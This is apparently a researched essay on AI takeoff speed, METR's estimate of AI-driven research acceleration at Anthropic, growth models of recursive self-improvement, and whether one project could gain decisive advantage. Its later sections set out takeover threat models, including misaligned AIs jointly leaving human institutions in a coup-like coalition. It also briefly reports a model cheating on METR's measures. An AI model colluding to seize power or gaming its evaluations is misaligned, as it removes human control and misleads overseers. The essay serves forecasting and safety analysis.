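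*AGI Ruin* appeared in June 2022, nearly six months before ChatGPT. In it, Yudkowsky called fast gains in ability likely, but he also assumed close competition, writing that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the first one could. Soares explained the same year that by a "sharp left turn" he did not mean recursive self-improvement, which he considered only one possible way for it to happen.

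By 2020, people were already arguing about whether the case for AI risk had changed. That year, the LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguished discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, partly to examine the claim that writers on AI risk had moved from a single self-improving "seed AI" to more moderate scenarios.

MIRI's emphasis has still changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky spent weeks defending a fast, local takeoff. By 2025 he and Soares were writing that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome, though they still thought a very fast one was decently likely. Harms, a MIRI researcher, said that one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that the core arguments don't need FOOM. If he found that useful to learn in 2025, outsiders had good reason to think FOOM was essential. In a December 2025 interview for The Great Simplification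 (*TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*), Soares described AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, copy themselves and build their own infrastructure. He thought people would most likely not survive them, whichever developer they came from.

MIRI did not invent this reply to escape the evidence, but it now relies on the parts of its old view that are hard to test with that evidence. A prediction about an endpoint is compatible with almost any history leading up to it, so gradual progress among many companies does little to refute or confirm it. But anyone who believed in the endpoint mainly because they expected one project to race ahead has lost a reason to believe in it.

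### What would change their minds?

Soares wrote in his 2022 essay that he would not be reassured if a language model came to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions. He expected AIs to score better and better on such tests before a sharp left turn, and thought the scores would give people a false sense of security. He admitted it was inconvenient that most of the early evidence he expected was already available, because people it had not convinced would probably stay unconvinced until too late.

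Soares named two things that could change his mind in time. One was AIs passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify the levels and only hoped to recognize them. An AI that proves important new theorems without turning on its developers looks like a possible example. But nobody can hold him to a level he never specified, and he could reasonably answer that proving theorems is not the same as mastering biotechnology and psychology.

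The other was a technical understanding of intelligence. With a good enough theory, researchers could work out whether abilities generalize further than goals, and how an AI's thinking changes when it gains the power to act against people. Agent foundations was meant to supply such a theory, but MIRI stopped expecting to have it in time.

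## Is AI-driven AI research now producing the expected break?

AI-driven AI research has not yet produced the expected break, although AI research has clearly sped up. MIRI's leaders think the decisive break is still ahead, and since 2008 the most widely discussed way for it to happen has been recursive self-improvement. By late 2026, AI was doing enough AI research for outsiders to try to measure the effect. Their best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is much less than the sudden escape Yudkowsky described, but it could be the start of one if the acceleration leads to further acceleration.

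### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

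METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

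The estimate of 1.9 depends a lot on the method. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

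Unreleased models also affect the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could suggest Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The internal models' scores don't fit that account, but they do fit a compromise that dprkay found by redrawing METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

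Outsiders can't tell whether the expected break is happening, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted evidence. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the question.

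Anthropic's public statements had been slightly more cautious. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

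### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

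The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) proposed one such factor in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts still running in November 2026. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that change to AI research assistants. Anthropic's rate of progress didn't roughly double until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the whole field should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have had only one. nostalgebraist therefore suggested that Anthropic's acceleration may just be the benefit of reasoning training, arriving a year late.

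METR's judgement is partly compatible with this, since it also doubted that AI caused most of the change in late 2025. But it thought, for reasons Anthropic redacted, that AI was the main cause of progress still being fast a year later. The two explanations predict different things for 2027. A better training method should raise the rate of progress once, while AI assistance should raise it again with each more capable generation of models. nostalgebraist described Anthropic's public scores since the change as rising in roughly a straight line, which fits a single increase better, but there are too few scores to be sure.

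If AI really has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training computation. If each contributed half of it before, and computation grows no faster now, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times.
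2. Researchers also need computation to run experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments are equally important, making software improve *x* times as fast takes *x*² times as much labor, or four to nine times as much here.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the required increase is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra stressed that this is as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten working days for each day that passed outside. It does not mean turning each researcher into a team of ten, who would get in each other's way. Employees informally reported a similar figure of about twelvefold.

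These steps greatly magnify any error in the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, and equal contributions from software and computation, software has to improve only 1.8 times as fast. By the second step, labor then increases about 3.2-fold.

Direct evidence on productivity is weaker. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but admitted that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he published this as a personal view and others at METR disagreed (Kwa 2026). In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold productivity increase very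 unlikely at that time.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November, the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. The loss measured how well each model predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) got their figure of a sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these results. By their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, more than in the previous three years combined.

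Loss had changed surprisingly little before then. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, such as the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

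One explanation for the sudden fall is a backlog of unapplied research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could have solved its pretraining problems, applied everything its human researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used its existing computing power. If the fall since late 2022 is spread evenly over four years, the rate is about 0.05 a year, which is twice the earlier rate but a third of the recent one.

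The acceleration might also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. The ECI showed no matching break. In December, three METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which could explain the discrepancy (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

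Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's own loss curve, which was not smooth. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky raised his old objection to smooth curves, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

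The loss record is therefore good evidence that one important part of AI development can suddenly speed up, but weak evidence for recursive self-improvement, because a backlog of human research would produce much the same record.

### When does self-improvement accelerate?

Economists who study growth have a simple model of this feedback. Let *A* be the level of AI software and *L* the amount of research labor. Then

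growth rate of *A* = *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make software improve only about 52% faster, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5, doubling the level of software makes further improvement about 29% slower, if the amount of labor stays the same.

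If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labor. *L* therefore rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that is 0.93, or about 7% less time. With β = 0.7 it is 1.07, or about 7% more. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and the time they take depends strongly on β:

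| β, with λ = 0.6 | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% less time | 4.7 times as long as the first |
| 0.5 | 7% less time | 7.5 times as long |
| 0.6 | the same time | 10 times as long |
| 0.7 | 7% more time | 13.9 times as long |

As Yudkowsky argued with the chain-reaction analogy, a small difference in returns decides whether self-improvement peters out or explodes. But near the threshold, the two cases look alike for a long time. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take nearly four years with β = 0.5 and seven years with β = 0.7. An observer who saw only the first two or three doublings would struggle to tell these cases apart. A takeoff lasting weeks would need a very short first doubling or returns far above the threshold.

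### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI studied the more realistic case in which AI does only part of it. Tadepalli asked when AI progress would cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software, with computing hardware held fixed.

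In Tadepalli's model, AI improves in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Neither can replace the other. Tadepalli rejects models in which enough first-year computer science students could always outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He thinks enough copies of a weak AI couldn't outdo him either.

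If AI becomes more efficient without learning to do new tasks, the tasks that only humans can do limit research output. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, an AI that could do half the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. For the tenfold gain that Cotra inferred at Anthropic, AI would need to be able to do at least 59% of them. If AI instead learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, developers have to spread the same chips over more and more work.

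Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research:

- Efficiency return: λη/β
- Capability return: λμ/[(1 − σ)β]

Here η is how quickly efficiency rises as AI software improves, μ is how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, and σ is how easily tasks substitute for each other. An explosion happens only if both returns are above 1. When AI does all the research and η = 1, only the first condition matters, and as before, it requires λ to be greater than β.

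Tadepalli estimated the capability return from METR's time horizons and took the efficiency return mostly from earlier research. The capability estimate was 3.45, well above the threshold, though its 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency estimate was 1.07, barely above the threshold, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He then ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from its plausible range, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them.

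The 49% figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the growth of efficiency. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculated that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning everything else would remove 24%. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. The figure is a good reason to take an explosion seriously, but someone with firm views about efficiency growth should arrive at a much higher or lower one.

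The model also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and for training larger models. Tom Davidson (2026), whose earlier work on these feedback loops Tadepalli builds on, considered both obstacles in *Updates from METR report*. He thought METR's report ruled out the strictest version of the first, in which the scarcer resource always limits progress. Extra labor would then have achieved very little, yet Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. But a shortage could still appear later, and some of the best algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs, as the transformer did.

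Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Even without an explosion, he expected full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report changed several prominent forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated that the use of AI had sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in their *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

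All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming companies did not deliberately slow down. They meant, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. When they extended various trends, they got dates for the superhuman researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they instead kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. That model had just failed badly, so its early date deserves less weight than the simple trends.

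Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and has joined OpenAI's board, made a similar forecast. Speaking for himself, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He reasoned that AI was increasingly automating its own development, which could quickly increase the amount and quality of research labor. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

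Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was more skeptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, his opponent, thought it more than 50% likely. Erdil said they disagreed mostly about whether better software alone, on fixed hardware and roughly fixed data, could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to expect that. His median date for full automation was 2040.

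People also disagree about whether AI can learn to do research as well as it has learned mathematics, where computers can check the answers. One critic argued that most of the work in AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers already have good measures, such as loss on unseen text or how fast an AI masters a new video game. But METR found cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that keeping a measure reliable may be harder than finding a good one.

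The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that no such explosion was imminent. He wrote in September, before METR reported its estimate. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubted that the debate about AI safety should center on this question (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

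These forecasts are less independent than they look. Lifland and his colleagues named METR's report as their biggest source, and Anthropic had redacted most of the report's best evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought the companies' earlier statements should already have persuaded them of much of this.

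### Would a fast ending support Yudkowsky or Christiano?

An intelligence explosion in 2027 would not by itself favor either of them, because both expected explosive progress once AI became good at AI research. They disagreed about what would come before it, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The way self-improvement has begun supports Christiano. AI that is mediocre at improving itself has come first, as he predicted. Researchers are now measuring a feedback loop that has roughly doubled the rate of progress, or at most tripled it. People also have some warning. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry in September to slow down. The company has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which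 Cotra thinks it has already crossed.

Current economic growth supports Yudkowsky. At 3% a year, world output grows by less than 13% in four years. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and output then doubled within a year, output would not have doubled over four years first, so takeoff would be fast by the test Christiano set in "Takeoff speeds". Christiano's own forecast therefore implies a real chance that his best-known prediction will fail. The prediction could still come true if superintelligent AIs needed several years to build factories and robots.

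Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observed that Christiano's picture of the future is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. But timing was central to Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky. A slow takeoff was supposed to give people years to learn from AIs that were already transforming the world. If Christiano's one-in-three possibility comes true, people will have had a year or two with AIs that speed up research, in an economy that has barely changed.

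If the acceleration fades instead, neither of them gains much support. That outcome would better fit the view of Hanson, who doubted that a few researchers with better tools could advance much faster than the wider economy.

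## Could gradual progress still leave one project in control?

Gradual progress could still leave one project in control, though a government or an alliance would have a better chance of taking control than a single company. The fifth claim in the local-takeoff premise was that the leader could decide the outcome. The record since 2019 doesn't test this claim directly, because no developer has been strong enough to try. The leading companies have usually stayed within months of each other, but even a lead that short might be decisive if progress became very fast and rivals couldn't copy the leader's work in time.

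### Thirty years' lead in a few months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

Kokotajlo compared armies from different years on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was 400 points stronger than the whole world had been around 1910. He thought the strongest country had been that far ahead of the world of 30 years earlier several times in the past three centuries. If a 30-year lead gave a 400-point advantage at that pace, a three-year lead should give the same advantage when progress is ten times as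 fast, and a lead of about four months should when it is a hundred times as fast.

One reader doubted the history because Germany in 1939 depended on imports, and the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and good steel to keep its tanks running. The reader also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States failed politically despite an enormous technological advantage. Most of the serious weapons there in 2001 dated from a war that ended in 1989.

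Another objection was that AI projects start out much smaller than countries. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's income when he landed, and ruled the country three years later. His example shows that income is a poor measure of the power to take over. But Cortés also had help from disease and local allies, which a technological lead doesn't provide.

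### Can a project afford to keep its discoveries secret?

In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" as AI became more powerful, and research to speed up much more than spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

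Christiano objected that companies share technology because customers pay for it, which funds more research. He argued that a company that refused to sell would fall behind companies that sold. He also argued that investors could not support it for long, because in a rapidly growing economy, anyone rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be comparatively poor a few years later. Kokotajlo replied that the secrecy had to last only a few years, and that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project.

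Wei Dai suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it worked. The leading AI companies now do roughly this, earning large revenues from their models while keeping the weights and many training methods secret. This weakens Christiano's objection considerably, but selling access also lets competitors distill the models.

Christiano accepted part of the conclusion. He agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

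### Kokotajlo's mistake

Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

Suppose the whole field makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else knows, which puts it a year ahead. Now suppose the field speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year and the leader has 150 that nobody else knows. The leader has more secrets than before, but its rivals could make that many discoveries in about eight weeks.

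Kokotajlo compared a leading project and its rival to two identical cars on a ramp leading to a highway. If one starts three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks. The wind represents public discoveries. If these account for 90% of the leader's progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

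He still believed that a project that kept a lead of a few months to three years would gain a decisive advantage. He also thought a company would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. So after the correction, the outcome depends on how much progress happens in private. The private share has probably risen since 2019, because the leading companies publish less, and it would rise further if a company's own AIs did most of its research.

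### How a constant lead can widen

In the extreme case, nobody shares anything. Suppose each lab's capability after *t* months is

*C*(*t*) = 1/(*T* − *t*),

where *T* is the month in which the formula would reach infinity. Real capability can't become infinite, so the formula can describe only the approach to that month. Let *T* be 12 for the leader and 15 for the follower. The follower always reaches the leader's present level exactly three months later, but the ratio between them, (15 − *t*)/(12 − *t*), keeps growing:

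| Month | Leader's capability (1 at the start) | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

If both labs had grown at the same exponential rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.25.

This curve assumes very strong feedback, since each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the economists' growth model with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes only 7% less time. If the first doubling again takes six months, a three-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.4 at the start and 1.9 after ten doublings. On the steeper curve, the ratio exceeds 250 after ten doublings. An acceleration that barely sustains itself would therefore widen a short lead very slowly.

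The explosion might also reach a limit. If the limit were the same for both labs and the leader reached it in month 11, the follower would reach it in month 14. The leader's fourfold advantage would disappear over those three months, so the leader would have to use it quickly or convert it into something more lasting.

The formula also omits computing power. If research output depends on software quality multiplied by the number of chips, a rival with four times as many chips would match a leader whose software is four times as good. The leader might respond by buying more chips, since its better software would let it earn more from each one. This would take longer if rivals already owned most of them.

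### How followers could catch up

The formula also assumes that none of the leader's progress leaks to followers. But a follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's work if it can use the leader's model. Parker Whitfill, an economist, gave the example of OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. If a competitor could use GPT-8 to train a GPT-9, it would take the lead without paying for the earlier models. Whitfill asked whether OpenAI would have any legal or technical way to prevent this. Others replied that companies could keep their best general models for their own research and sell weaker or narrower ones.

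A competitor could still erase the lead by stealing the leader's newest weights in month 11, if it had enough chips and expertise to use them. Weights from month 9 would reduce the leader's advantage only from fourfold to threefold, because the leader has tripled its capability since then. So the faster progress becomes, the more recent the stolen weights have to be to close the gap.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can stop top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and think a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four or five.

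In the November 2026 interview with Patel, Christiano also thought the labs' security was too weak. If a company built very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety reasons, he saw a good chance that the AI, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. The company could then no longer slow down, even if its models were plainly going wrong. He wanted the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their weights and research secrets. Theft would make a local takeoff less likely, but it would also take away the time a careful leader could have spent on safety.

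A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected AI secrets to become much harder to steal. Once AIs did all the sensitive research, no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. AIs further into the intelligence explosion would also be better at stopping cyberattacks. The reader thought even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But almost no humans would then be checking the AIs' work, and the nation would have to trust AIs it had barely had time to test.

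### Would governments allow it?

Governments have strong reasons to stop a company from becoming more powerful than they are. In September 2026, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warned that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and that even the prospect of one could provoke international conflict. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper recommends that governments put auditors inside AI companies and develop ways to limit how fast capabilities grow. IFP, a policy institute, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

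A rival state might use force against the leading project. Under a proposed policy called mutual assured AI malfunction, states would threaten to sabotage, or as a last resort bomb, any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay a leader but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make the large, vulnerable data centers unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that neither side could tell when the other had reached the dangerous point, so both might be ready to attack on weak evidence.

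Government intervention could also create the single project it was meant to prevent. If a state took over its leading AI company and gave it the other companies' chips, that project would have a much larger lead than any company has now. In his review, Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the US government with its AI's help, through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than by fighting it.

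### From a lead in AI to power over others

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the assumption that early advantages last, partly on the grounds that more efficient methods let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources.

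Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead is enough to take control. An AI thirty steps beyond today's might defeat everyone who has today's AI, but not a rival whose AI is only one step behind. They also cite the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced comparatively slowly, so a country with very capable AI might still need years to build the weapons it designs. An AI that found a way to disable an opponent's nuclear forces would be a much more dangerous exception.

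A country might instead become dominant by outgrowing the rest, without fighting anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson used the same kind of curve as above, in which a larger economy grows faster. He found that the leader would need more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculated that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%.

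The leading country would also have to stop its technology from spreading, and its own companies would have little interest in helping. American companies could earn a lot by using their AI to show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, but Germany would then have those robots. Davidson concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort. He thought the United States and its allies were most likely to manage this, by extending their controls on chip exports.

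Davidson thought it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single company would gain control. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which are worth about $400 trillion in total. If the company acquired $1 trillion of this capital and had nine months before its rivals caught up, doubling every month would turn it into $1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion. Davidson expected physical capital to take about a year to double soon after human-level AI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first.

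Sytsma (2026) studied a similar question in *Decisive Economic Advantage* for RAND, a research organization that advises governments. The model follows two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader can extend its lead because better AI can speed up further AI research, wider use can produce data that improves the AI, and extra income can pay for more chips. Knowledge also spreads from the leader to the follower, which tends to narrow the gap.

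Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports that in 40–60% of 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. This took a median of about ten years when AI sped up its own development, though some runs took only three. In 82 runs, the leader gained this advantage without AI speeding up its own development, almost always by reinvesting its income in computing power.

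The follower's best defense was to act early. When it waited until the leader was five times as rich, slowing the leader's research and limiting its growth prevented more than 90% of the outcomes from reinvestment, but only 12% of those from an intelligence explosion. These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for very uncertain quantities, so they aren't forecasts. The model also measures income instead of military power, and assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and stays under control. It supports the possibility of lasting dominance by a bloc of countries much more than it supports Yudkowsky's picture of one project taking over within weeks.

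A RAND strategy paper lists whether any single actor can gain a decisive advantage as one of its five main uncertainties. Clark (2026) describes the paper in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

### What if all the leading AIs are misaligned?

All these scenarios assume that the winner controls its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an intelligence explosion makes this less likely, because people have less time to test each new system. The country or company that won the race might then have no advantage, because its AI would be in control.

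Several competing AIs could also take power together, even if each were too weak to win alone. By the time of his review, Kokotajlo was thinking less about one project's advantage and more about AIs turning against people at the same time. He compared this to a coup, with powerful AIs leaving the human institutions they work for and forming a new coalition.

Whether more labs make the world safer depends on what one AI can do. Suppose five labs each have an independent 20% chance of building a misaligned AI. If one well-behaved AI can restrain the others, the danger is that all five labs build misaligned ones, and the chance of that is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If one misaligned AI is enough for a catastrophe, the danger is that at least one lab builds one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, compared with 20% for a single lab.

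The labs are also not independent. If four of them stole the leader's model, all five AIs would probably share its faults, and the chance that all five were misaligned would be close to 20%. Distillation and shared training methods might have a similar but weaker effect. Copying keeps any one lab from getting far ahead, but it also lowers the chance that another lab's AI will behave well when the leader's does not.

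Competition can also make each lab less careful. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a mathematical model of firms that can stop or keep racing towards a disaster. When the firms trust each other very little, they race until the disaster happens, with probability one. At intermediate trust, they might stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In this model, a second firm provides no protection unless each has good reason to believe that the other will stop too.
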